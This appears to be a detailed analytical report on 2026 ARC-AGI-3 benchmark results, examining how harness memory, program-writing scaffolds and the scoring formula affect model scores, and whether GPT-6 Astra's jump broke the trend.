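Opus 4.8, the next Claude model, made some of these errors less often in the games that ARC Prize described in June. In AR25, a blue object moved three cells left when an orange one moved three cells right, and by the fifth frame Opus 4.8 had identified the two as reflections of each other about column 31. It cleared the level in 24 actions, compared with 136 for Opus 4.7.

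In DC22, a maze game, Opus 4.7 used 295 actions and 17 restarts without identifying which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 discovered that switches connected the parts of the maze and cleared three levels. On the fourth, it used about 490 more actions on five theories that contradicted one another. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% overall, so writing down a correct rule in one game, or even over several levels, was not enough for a high score.

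ARC Prize's two accounts of how Opus 4.7 played AR25 disagree. In May it said the model had correctly interpreted the mirrored movement by the fourth step. In June it wrote that the model had cleared the level by brute force and "never verbalized the rule". The accounts may describe different plays, since the May study included several of each game, or the analysts may have judged the same text differently. Either way, a single example is weak evidence of what a model usually understands.

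Claude Opus 5 expressed such rules as equations in July. The Decoder reports that researchers had not previously seen a model translate these games into algebraic notation and work out reflection equations for itself. MindStudio's *How Claude Opus 5 Cracked ARC-AGI-3 With Algebraic Reasoning*, a post on a software company's blog, puts one of the equations into words as "four center equals two times axis minus five center". The four and the five are presumably colour codes. In symbols:

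c₄ = 2m − c₅

Here c₄ and c₅ are the positions of the centres of the colour-4 and colour-5 objects, and m is the position of the mirror line. Suppose the line is at column 31, as in Opus 4.8's description of AR25. If the colour-5 object is at column 25, six cells left of the line, the colour-4 object is at 62 − 25 = 37, six cells right of it. If the colour-5 object moves three cells left to column 22, the colour-4 object moves three cells right to column 40.

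Opus 4.8 had already stated that kind of rule in words, but the equation lets a model calculate where the second object will end up without trying the move, and work backwards to find the move it needs. Opus 5 got further in the games than Opus 4.8. ARC Prize recorded it completing five Public environments that no model had beaten before, and The Decoder adds that it played four of them at or above human level.

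It is less certain whether Opus 5 learned the rules or recognised them. Guanghan Ning runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness. On one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them by exploring. On another with a less familiar combination of rules, it scored below Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Kamradt replied that one weak result could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. That is a reasonable answer for a single game, but we would need detailed results from many more unfamiliar games to know how broad the improvement is.

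### How to read Astra's notes

On the Standard harness, Astra has to write down anything it will need to remember. ARC Prize published several fragments of Astra's notes from the game S5I5, which has coloured, arm-like mechanisms that change length and a hub that rotates. The table follows ARC Prize's explanations, but the arrow's direction and the meaning of the plus and minus signs are inferred from the notation.

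| Astra's note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, with the colour-8 arm pointing down. The colour-14 arm has length 1. |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Clicking at (39,4) shortens the colour-9 arm, clicking at (49,18) turns the hub, and clicking at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 arm. |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Lengthen the colour-8 arm to 3, pull the colour-10 arm back to 2, then shorten the colour-8 arm to 1. |

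Together the fragments form a small working model of the game. The top line describes the state of the board, the middle line lists what the player can change and where to click, and the bottom line is a plan. Astra receives the board as 4,096 colour codes, but most don't affect the next decision. From a few lengths and one rotation, it can predict what the board will look like after a series of clicks.

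The plan lengthens the colour-8 arm, changes the colour-10 arm, and then shortens the colour-8 arm again. This makes sense only if Astra expected the longer colour-8 arm to do something useful in the meantime, perhaps moving an obstacle or making room. Knowing what each button does would not be enough to produce this plan. In CD82, by contrast, Opus 4.7 knew two of the controls but never found an order in which to use them.

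The fragments don't show how Astra discovered the rules. Astra wrote them on the eighth level, when it already knew the game well. Notes from the first twenty or thirty actions would show much more about how it learned, including any wrong guesses and why it dropped them. A published fragment from another game, WA30, gives only a turn number, a position, a direction and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. It shows careful tracking, which is useful over hundreds of moves, but no particular insight into the rules.

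ARC Prize had seen similar shorthand from other models and thought that Astra's stood out for its precision and density. ARC Prize has experience reading these recordings, but it published no measure of precision or density. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was impressed by the same examples in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build such models. He also wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody knows the answer.

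### Fewer actions than people

The other half of Kamradt's claim is about efficiency. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve these games would need many more actions than a person, but it acknowledged that the best models no longer fit that expectation.

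These figures come from the Provider Adapter at max effort, where Astra scored 98.6%. They show that Astra can work out nearly all of the games with little trial and error if it keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. This is evidence against the idea that Astra succeeded by brute force, since a model that tried everything would use many more actions than people do.

They are much less informative about the 62.7% from the Standard harness. That score could come from efficient play on some levels and failure on the rest, or from inefficient play on a larger number of levels. ARC Prize observed that models tend to either fail a game or play it efficiently, which favours the first explanation, but the 96% can't confirm it because Astra was playing with a different kind of memory.

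The announcement also has no matching figures for GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so it doesn't establish how much more efficient Astra is than its predecessors. About six weeks earlier, Opus 5 had already played four of its five newly beaten environments at human level or better, so efficient play in a game the model understands is not new with Astra. The clearer change is that Astra understands more games, which the Standard scores also suggest.

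"Efficient" here refers only to the number of actions, which ARC Prize chose because it is a sensible measure of how much experience a player needs. Models can think without a time limit between moves, while the human testers had one. At list prices, Astra's max run with the Provider Adapter cost about $315 per environment, far more than the roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid its testers.

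### Whether the notes explain the score

The published examples, from GPT-5.5's Breakout theory to Astra's shorthand, would suggest steady progress in building models of unfamiliar games even if the typical notes had changed much less. In May, ARC Prize was explaining why two models had failed, so it picked instructive failures. In September, it was explaining a record score, and it quoted notes from just two games. The comparison is therefore between some of the spring models' worst moments and some of Astra's best. All the published examples also appear to come from the Public set, whereas the 62.7% score comes from the harder Semi-Private set.

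Good notes could also be a by-product, since a model that understands a game will tend to write clear notes about it. On the Standard harness the notes must help, because a model that wrote none would have to start afresh on every turn. This shows that the content of the notes matters, but not that the algebraic shorthand is better than plain sentences stating the same facts, or that either explains the difference between Astra and Sol.

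A fair comparison would give every model the same environments, preferably unpublished ones, and the same harness and system prompt. Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have already played under the same prompt, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 would have to play again because ARC Prize rewrote the prompt after their runs. Each model would need to play each game several times, and the researchers would have to use every play, including the uninteresting ones. They would also have to match effort settings, by the amount of thinking where possible.

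People who didn't know which model had written the notes, or how the play ended, would then mark them against the correct strategy. ARC Prize already wrote such strategies for the Public games in May. The markers should use notes from a fixed early point in each level, before the model has passed that level, because a puzzle is easy to explain after solving it. Kamradt's interpretation would be much stronger if accurate early notes predicted success equally well for Sol and Astra, and Astra wrote them more often.

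That would still be a correlation. To find out whether the notes cause the success, researchers would have to experiment with them. They could stop Astra mid-game, give its notes to Sol, and let Sol play on. If Sol played well, the difference between the models would lie mostly in discovering the rules. If Sol still failed, it would lie at least partly in planning or in carrying out the plan. Researchers could also rewrite Astra's shorthand as ordinary English without changing the facts. A drop in Astra's score would then be evidence that the notation itself helps. A third test would be to insert a false rule and measure how long Astra takes to detect it.

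A smaller version of this test could compare Astra's notes from existing runs. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no hidden reasoning as it did at low effort. If its notes from the low-effort runs are less detailed or less accurate, that would support the idea that the notes affect the score, though the amount of hidden reasoning also differs between the two settings.

Some evidence supports ARC Prize's view. Its technical report describes older models that solved certain environments once someone had given them a good strategy, which suggests that they could carry out a plan but couldn't find one. MindStudio mentions reports that Opus 4.6 scored better when prompts and extra software got it to use a similar algebraic approach, but it cites no source. If older models mainly lacked a correct account of the game, then a model that writes such accounts for itself has improved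 on their main weakness. However, the strategies in the technical report came from people, and nobody has yet published a test of an older model playing from Astra's notes.

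## The view that earlier models were held back by the test's handling of memory

OpenAI has a different explanation for the low scores of its models before Astra. On 29 July 2026, about three weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's Standard harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every move. Sol scored almost three times as high on the Public set when it could keep that reasoning. If losing it held Sol back that much, part of the rise to Astra's 62.7% could come from coping better with the harness rather than playing the games better.

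### What the Standard harness kept and what it deleted

Models like Sol first generate reasoning text that the user doesn't see, and then write a visible reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the reply can be free text that names an action or a structured answer with exactly one action. Each move is therefore a new request, and the model has no memory of earlier moves beyond what the harness includes in that request.

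Take LS20 again, where stepping on a white plus turns the key. In the harness that OpenAI examined, a turn went like this:

1. The harness sent the model the conversation so far, ending with the current frame.
2. The model thought in private. It might conclude, for example, that the plus turns the key and that the key needs two more turns.
3. The model replied with a move and, if it chose, a short note.
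4. The harness made the move, added the reply and the new frame to the conversation, and threw away the private thinking.
5. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and notes but not the reasoning behind them. If the note didn't include what the plus does, the model had to work it out again from the frames, and again on the turn after that. OpenAI saw Sol spend a long time on each action and make little progress.

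The 175,000-character limit leaves room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 colour codes each, and fewer once notes and formatting are included. The human baseline for the second level of LS20 is 123 actions, so a model playing at that pace would lose the start of the level well before finishing it. It would also lose its early notes, unless it had copied them into later replies.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller memory for ARC Prize's reference agents, which received ten messages containing the last three to five boards. These agents may be older or simpler than the harness OpenAI examined. If the launch models played with so little memory, that would be another reason they scored below 1%.

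### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI connected Sol to the games through its own API and turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's hidden thinking in the conversation, so it helps from the second move onwards. *Compaction* summarises the conversation once it gets too long. The summary also loses information, but it can drop thousands of colour codes that no longer matter while keeping a rule from level 1. Deleting the oldest messages removes the rule along with the codes.

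With the Standard harness, Sol at max effort scored 13.3% on the 25 Public games. With the two settings on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text customers pay for). No frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level of the game OpenAI chose for its demonstration, but Sol solved all six with the settings on. OpenAI noticed that the model reasoned less before each action, because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game, and that it followed a strategy for longer.

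The gain of 25 points equals about six complete games. The upper limit for luck used earlier in this report is about 12 points for two scores on 25 games, so the gain is probably real. OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize has since built a harness with the same two features and seen even larger gains with Astra. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction.

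With better memory, Sol scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 did without it. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a paper on another harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the Public set with the Standard harness. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% comes from the harder Semi-Private set. The result therefore did not put Sol ahead of Opus 5, although The Decoder's headline said OpenAI claimed it did.

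The same confusion between test sets affects the figure for Claude Fable 5. *Schema* traces ARC Prize's estimate of about 20% for Fable-class models to a post about the Public set, so it should be compared with Sol's Public score of 13.3%, not its Semi-Private score of 7.8%. If Fable 5's score dropped between the two sets in the same proportion as Sol's, it would have scored about 12% on the Semi-Private set.

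### Models that write programs

Other researchers gave the models more than memory. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Public set in five set-ups.

| Set-up | What it adds | Sol's Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Visible notes only | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | Files for notes, and code execution | 62.3% |
| Nvidia's harness | A program that models the game, plus a memory system | 85.1% |
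| Schema | A program of the game that the harness checks and searches | 96.7% |

The Nvidia score comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), and the Codex and Schema scores come from the Schema paper. All five runs used the same underlying model, so 13.3% isn't the limit of what Sol could do. However, only the change from the first row to the second is mainly about memory. From the third row on, the model can also run code, which handles some of the task for it.

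In Schema, the model writes a program P that predicts what the next move will do:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the current frame, aₜ is the action, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next frame. zₜ holds whatever the program needs to remember that isn't visible on the board. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. On level 3 of LS20, for example, the program got 138 of 139 moves right, but it predicted that the key would stay orange on the new colour tile, and the key turned blue. The model added a rule for the tile, and the revised program got all 139 right.

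The model can then search for a solution inside its program without using actions in the real game. On that level, the search examined 795 different states and found a 15-move route. The harness plays each route one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction, so the model can correct its program before continuing.

*Schema* also reports how the system scored without each of these parts, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten Public games with the largest human action counts. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the search, 52.4% when it no longer stopped at wrong predictions, and 58.8% when the model kept its theory in prose instead of a program. In one level of the game CN04, the prose version needed 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the program version.

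One objection to scores like these is that a search program does the planning, one of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. The objection is fair with regard to planning, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the scores entirely, because the model still has to discover the rules by playing before it can write a program that predicts the game.

### Why the Schema scores need care

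Schema first drew attention for scores of about 99% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 combined, and about 95% with Sol. Both scores included reruns. Opus 4.8, or Sol at xhigh effort, played every game first. If it scored below 80% on a game, Fable 5 or Sol at max effort, respectively, played that game again, and the higher of the two scores counted.

A rule like this can only raise a score. A model that wins a game half the time and otherwise scores zero would average 50% with one attempt, but 75% if it got a second attempt with the same odds after every failure. Fox and colleagues therefore treat Schema's released runs as the best of two.

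The later Schema paper gives each model's score on its own: 99.2% for Fable 5, 96.7% for Sol at max, 91.8% for Sol at xhigh and 86.1% for Opus 4.8. So the rerun rule made Opus 4.8 look better than it was, but the near-perfect scores didn't depend on the rule.

The bigger problem is that all of this was done on the Public set. Schema's developers had no access to the Semi-Private games, and anyone who builds a harness around the Public games can fit it, even unintentionally, to their kinds of objects and rules. Luo and colleagues describe Kepler, a harness that scored 100% on all 25 games with Opus 5. That score came from final replays, after Kepler's author had developed it on those same games. The author also reported an earlier perfect run that was invalid because source code had leaked to the model.

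Such help works unevenly. According to ARC Prize's technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one developed at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. An average over 25 known games is weak evidence of how often a harness will help on 55 unknown ones.

### A complete record, and Astra's own tools

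The Duke team's current harness, PRO-LONG, is a simpler test of the value of memory because it adds little more than a searchable file of the whole game. Fox and colleagues compared it with the same kind of coding agent without the file. That agent could already run code and save notes, but adding the file raised its score on the Public set by an average of 18 points across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

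GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% using PRO-LONG and at most 500 actions per game. It had scored 0.43% on the Semi-Private set in the spring. Part of the gap comes from the easier games and part from code, but the PRO-LONG result makes it hard to believe that GPT-5.5 simply couldn't learn such games.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG and reported that it built a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for plans. In TU93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. For some of the more complicated games, it wrote small software libraries.

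The announcement gives no score for these runs, and ARC Prize regards them as the combined performance of a model and its tools. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter are easier to interpret because ARC Prize doesn't give models tools by default. *Algebraic World Model* lists Astra's adapter run as executing code, but this is probably a mistake, since ARC Prize's announcement mentions code only for PRO-LONG.

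### Scores with the Provider Adapter

The Provider Adapter gives a model the two features that OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize ran Astra with it on the Semi-Private set at every effort setting:

| Reasoning effort | Score with the adapter | Cost | Gain over the Standard harness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
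| medium | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

With the adapter, Astra's scores vary by only 3.2 points across effort settings, compared with 45 points on the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs took a little over a quarter of the time and used about half the tokens.

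Later models show the same pattern. The figures in the middle column below come from ARC Prize's *Results* list. They are almost certainly adapter scores, because they are far above the same models' Standard scores.

| Model | Score with the adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% (incomplete) |
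| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | 65.1% (low effort) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% |

ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra together with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, so the 100% could be either model's score. The six Standard scores span 31 points, while the six adapter scores span fewer than four. With the adapter, the test is too easy to rank the leading models of late 2026. Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score by more than ten points but ranks fourth of the six with the adapter.

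### Did the Standard harness change before Astra's run?

If ARC Prize had relaxed the Standard harness's memory limits between July and September, Astra would have had more memory than Sol, and their scores would not be comparable. ARC Prize mentioned no such change in its announcement, and its description of the harness matches what OpenAI found in July. But the announcement doesn't specify whether the harness still deleted messages beyond 175,000 characters.

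Astra's scores with no reasoning effort suggest that losing the older part of the conversation, or some similar limit, lowered its score on the Standard harness. At that setting the model produces no hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score by 61.5 points, so something else must explain the gain. The most obvious explanation is that the adapter summarises the older part of the conversation, which the Standard harness drops, although the two interfaces could differ in other ways.

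Even a large unannounced change would not explain Astra's lead. At most, ARC Prize could plausibly have given Astra the same memory that OpenAI gave Sol in its experiment. That roughly tripled Sol's score, and three times 7.8% is still under 24%.

### Why 7.8% and 99.9% don't belong together

The widely shared comparison of Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% mixes the two harnesses, so it changes the model and the memory at the same time. (The second number also varies. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's draft for the press had 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at max effort, and its live post had 99.99%.)

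A fair version needs four scores, and one of them is missing:

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No Semi-Private run; perhaps 22 to 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The range for Sol is a rough calculation from OpenAI's experiment on the Public set. Sol's Semi-Private score would reach 22% if the two settings multiplied it by the same factor as on the Public set, or 33% if they added the same 25 points. An estimate of about 30% for Sol with the adapter fits this range, but its origin is unclear, since neither OpenAI's July post nor ARC Prize's announcement contains it. It therefore shouldn't appear beside 99.9% as if ARC Prize had measured it.

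The score rises 92 points, from 7.8% for Sol on the Standard harness to 99.9% for Astra with better memory. If the model changes first, Astra adds 55 points and better memory adds the other 37. If memory improves first, it adds between 15 and 25 points to Sol's score, and the change to Astra adds the remaining 67 to 77. The new model accounts for more than half of the rise in either order.

Measured scores on the Public set support this. Sol scored 38.3% there with retained reasoning and compaction, and *Algebraic World Model* reports 100% for Astra. The two setups don't match exactly, because OpenAI ran Sol's test with its own software and ARC Prize's adapter is a separate implementation. Still, a gap of more than 60 points is too large to be explained by small differences between two harnesses with the same main features.

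### One interface for all, or each company's own

ARC Prize defended its harness when OpenAI published the experiment, telling The Decoder that official scores use one standardised approach, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. In September, ARC Prize added that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to preserve. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions.

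François Chollet had already objected to custom harnesses at the benchmark's launch, when the company Symbolica published a high score with one. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, the user lairv passed on the developers' claim that their harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts. His objection applies to a harness whose instructions contain hints about the games, but not to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI offers for any task and which contain no advice about puzzles.

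OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way customers do. It trains its models to keep their hidden reasoning and to continue from summaries, so a harness that removes both tests them under conditions they were not trained for. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's argument, because the human testers, though they had no scratch pad, could still remember their thoughts from one key press to the next.

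ARC Prize still has a good reason for caution. It can read a model's visible notes but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and each company designs its own memory features. A difference between two adapter scores could therefore come from the models or from the quality of the companies' memory software. This is a serious problem for a test of which model learns better, though it may not matter to someone choosing a product.

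A shared interface doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Decoder reported an unresolved dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested through an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude interface had. If so, Opus 5 may have had an advantage over Sol in July. The comparison between Sol and Astra is more reliable, since both are OpenAI models and presumably accessed the games the same way.

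ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, which is the sensible solution.

### Whether better notes count as better problem-solving

The test's handling of memory explains a large part of the low scores before Astra, but not Astra's wide lead over Sol, which holds both with the Standard harness and with better memory. It does affect how the 62.7% score should be interpreted.

With the adapter, Astra scored 98.0% at low effort, so it could solve nearly all of the games. With the Standard harness it scored 17.5%. Since the rules of the games were the same, the 80-point gap must come mostly from information that Astra lost during play. At max effort it lost much less, probably because it wrote better notes. For a model this strong, the Standard score seems to measure how well it can do without its memory more than how well it can work out a game.

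The test's handling of memory explains only part of Sol's low score. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol earned well under half the available points on the easier set. It no longer depended on visible notes in that test, as it had on the Standard harness, so it must also have been worse than Astra at finding the rules or at using them.

Writing good notes can be a form of problem-solving, depending partly on what the notes contain. To write down the correct rule and a workable plan, a model must understand the game and know which of 4,096 cells matter. That skill is useful for any task too long for a model to remember in full. The Schema test with prose supports this view, since the same model did worse when it recorded its theory in a less exact form.

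Some of the skill is specific to this harness, however. A model has to anticipate that its private reasoning will disappear and write it down in time. GPT-5.5 often failed to do this in the spring, when the prompt only hinted at it. An instruction can fix that without making a model better at games. Fox and colleagues found that tools for writing notes added little once their agents could search a complete record. Good notes help most when the software removes other kinds of memory, which OpenAI's own products don't do.

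The most useful missing result is a run of GPT-5.6 Sol with the Provider Adapter on the Semi-Private set. Sol's Standard run cost $25,100, and the adapter run would probably cost less because the model would produce fewer tokens. A score near 30% would mean that most of Astra's lead comes from learning and playing the games better. A score of 80% would mean that Sol could already solve most of the games in July, and that the 55-point gap on the Standard harness came largely from differences in what the models wrote down.

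## Whether Astra's score broke the trend

Astra's 62.7% could be a sudden gain by one model or another step in a rise that was already fast. ARC Prize takes the first view and called Astra a step change. But the record had risen twentyfold between 1 June and 24 July, before Astra came out. When ARC Prize announced Opus 4.8's 1.5% in June, a reader named Daniel Abyan replied that the acceleration was "insane" and work on a fourth test should begin.

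### The record scores in log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing gains in score, because a score can't go below 0 or above 100. Suppose a few games are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between. A model that improves steadily will pass few new games at first, then many, then few again, so its score will rise sharply in the middle without any sudden improvement in the model.

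Log-odds correct for this. The odds are the share of points won divided by the share lost, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Astra scored 62.7%, which gives odds of 1.68 (62.7 / 37.3) and log-odds of 0.52. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and each increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Record holder | Date (2026) | Score | Log-odds | Step | Days since the last record |
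|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June | 1.5% | −4.18 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | −2.47 | 1.71 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | −0.84 | 1.63 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 0.52 | 1.36 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 1.46 | 0.94 | 68 |

Astra's gain was the largest of the three in percentage points, but it was smaller in log-odds than the two before it and took the longest. A straight line in log-odds through the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 results would have reached 84% by 2 September, so Astra scored below the summer's trend on that scale.

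The pace did change, though, and if that was a break in the trend, it started before Astra. The record rose by roughly 0.5 log-odds a month in the spring, counting from Opus 4.6's rescored 0.51%, then by about 1.5 a month from June to September, and by about 0.4 a month after Astra.

These numbers can't prove that a trend existed, because they are all record scores, and a list of records can never go down. The table leaves out Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, which all scored under 5% between 16 July and 2 September. It also has only four points, and many other curves would pass close to them.

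The list of record holders also depends partly on which models ARC Prize tested. Fable 5 might have scored about 12% on the Semi-Private set in June, though this is a guess based on its Public score. If so, Sol would never have held the record, and the three steps up to Astra would be 2.2, 1.2 and 1.4.

Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near zero. One more completed game would have raised Opus 4.8's log-odds by 0.8, about half a step, but Astra's by only 0.08. The launch scores are even less reliable. Opus 4.6's change from 0.25% to 0.51%, probably caused only by a new baseline, is an increase of 0.7 in log-odds.

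### How the scoring formula can make steady progress look abrupt

Suppose three successive models finish every level, the first with four times as many actions as a human, the second with twice as many and the third with the same number. Each model is twice as efficient as the one before. Because ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, they score 6%, 25% and 100%, and the last improvement looks four times as large as the first. momom2 raised a related objection, arguing that squaring makes the score informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance.

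Whether this happened to the real scores depends on how the models lost points. The table converts each score under three simple assumptions, with six levels per game.

| Model | Finishes everything, but slowly: actions compared with the baseline | Plays at human pace, then gets stuck: levels per game | Finishes a game perfectly or gets nothing: games out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Not possible | 0.3 | 0.8 |
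| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 times | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Opus 5 | 1.8 times | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Astra | 1.3 times | 4.6 | 34.5 |

If the models finished every game but did so slowly, Opus 5 made the larger advance, because it halved the number of actions Sol needed, while Astra cut Opus 5's number by about 30%. If they got stuck partway through the games, Opus 5 gained 1.8 levels per game and Astra gained 1.5. Astra's gain is worth more points only because later levels have more weight. Astra made the larger advance only if the models either finished a game or scored nothing on it. In that case, Opus 5 finished 12 more games than Sol, and Astra finished 18 more than Opus 5.

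The first assumption can't be right for the whole period. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, but the limit on actions means a model that finished every level would score at least 4%. ARC Prize also observed that models tend either to fail a game or to play it at about human efficiency. If so, squaring exaggerates changes less.

Some published results do show agents finishing levels slowly. Wizwand's *Exploration on ARC-AGI-3*, a page that collects results from papers, lists an agent called MAP that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in May. In TU93, the maze with guards, MAP finished four levels and scored 3.34%. The Public games average about seven levels. If TU93 has seven, finishing four at human pace would have earned 35.7%, so MAP used about 3.3 times as many actions as a human. In WA30 it finished two levels and scored 6.67%, which implies about 1.3 times as many actions by the same reasoning. Over six games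 it finished 18 levels for an average score of 6.8%, while a simpler agent with the same model finished one level. A real improvement in play barely showed in the score, at least for an older model with extra software.

The evidence suggests that the record holders got stuck partway through games. After Opus 5's run, The Decoder reported that models had solved six of the 25 Public games. Even if Opus 5 solved all six perfectly, those games would account for only 24 points of its 40.7% score on that set, so the other 17 or so points must have come from games it didn't finish.

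A similar calculation works for Astra. ARC Prize counts 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all six settings on both the Public and Semi-Private sets, which have 80 games in total, there were 480 combinations. Astra solved nearly everything with the Provider Adapter, so 167 should be close to the number it solved with the Standard harness, about 35% of the total. But its Standard scores on the Semi-Private set average 45% over the six settings, and its Public scores were presumably higher. At least 10 of those 45 points would then come from unfinished games.

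So the all-or-nothing pattern seems to apply to levels more than to whole games. A model plays well until it reaches a level it can't work out, and then it stops scoring.

The limit on actions strengthens this pattern. In a six-level game, a model might play level 1 at human pace but need slightly more than five times the baseline on level 2. ARC Prize stops it there, so it never plays levels 3 to 6, which carry 18 of the 21 points, and it scores 4.8%. A slightly better model might finish level 2 with 4.9 times the baseline, having learned how the game works, and play the rest at human pace. It would score 91%. The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report calls the limit's effect negligible because such a slow level would earn almost nothing anyway, but this leaves out the points lost on later levels.

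### How precisely the steps are known

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so luck affects the measured gaps between the models' scores. The standard error (the typical distance between one run's score and the average of many) is at most 6.5 points for Astra, 6.2 for Opus 5 and 3.6 for Sol. Astra's leads over the other two are too large to be due to luck.

Whether Astra broke the trend is a harder question, because it depends on whether Astra's step was larger than the one before. The steps were 22.4 points from Sol to Opus 5 and 32.5 points from Opus 5 to Astra, so Astra's was larger by 10.1 points. Opus 5's score is the end of one step and the start of the next, so any error in it counts twice:

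√( 6.5² + (2 × 6.2)² + 3.6² ) ≈ 14.5 points

The 10.1-point difference is well within that. If Opus 5 scored five points too low by chance, its step and Astra's were about the same size. Even without converting the scores to log-odds, one run per model is not enough to show that Astra's step was unusually large.

The log-odds steps of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4 are no more reliable. With the same upper limits, their standard errors are about 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so the true steps could easily have been quite uneven, and the similarity of the estimates may be a coincidence.

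A separate problem is that Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% at low effort, although ARC Prize's leaderboard notes describe scores as typically levelling off as thinking time increases. The gap is 2.2 times its largest possible standard error. Chance would produce a gap that size about 3% of the time in one comparison, but Astra's six settings offer five comparisons between neighbours, and people notice the oddest one. The probability that at least one of the five would look this odd is roughly 15%. The true errors are probably smaller than the upper limit, which makes luck less likely. The way the Standard harness keeps visible notes could also plausibly explain the gap, but the evidence comes from only one pair of runs.

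Four runs at each setting would halve the part of the error that comes from luck during play. For Astra at max, three more runs would cost about $78,000. Spending the money on Opus 5 would be better for measuring the trend, because its error counts twice. Three more runs at $20,700 each would reduce the 14.5 points to under 10. Repeated runs would also show which games a model always solves, which it never solves and which depend on luck.

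More runs on the same 55 games wouldn't show whether those games happen to suit one model. Only new games could do that.

### Sudden jumps at different companies

Over the summer and early autumn, several other models made gains in log-odds similar to Astra's. If Astra alone had jumped, the others should have stayed well behind for some time.

| Earlier model | Later model | Days between them | Gain in log-odds |
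|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | 53 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | 55 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 4.6% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 52.7% | 27 | 3.1 |
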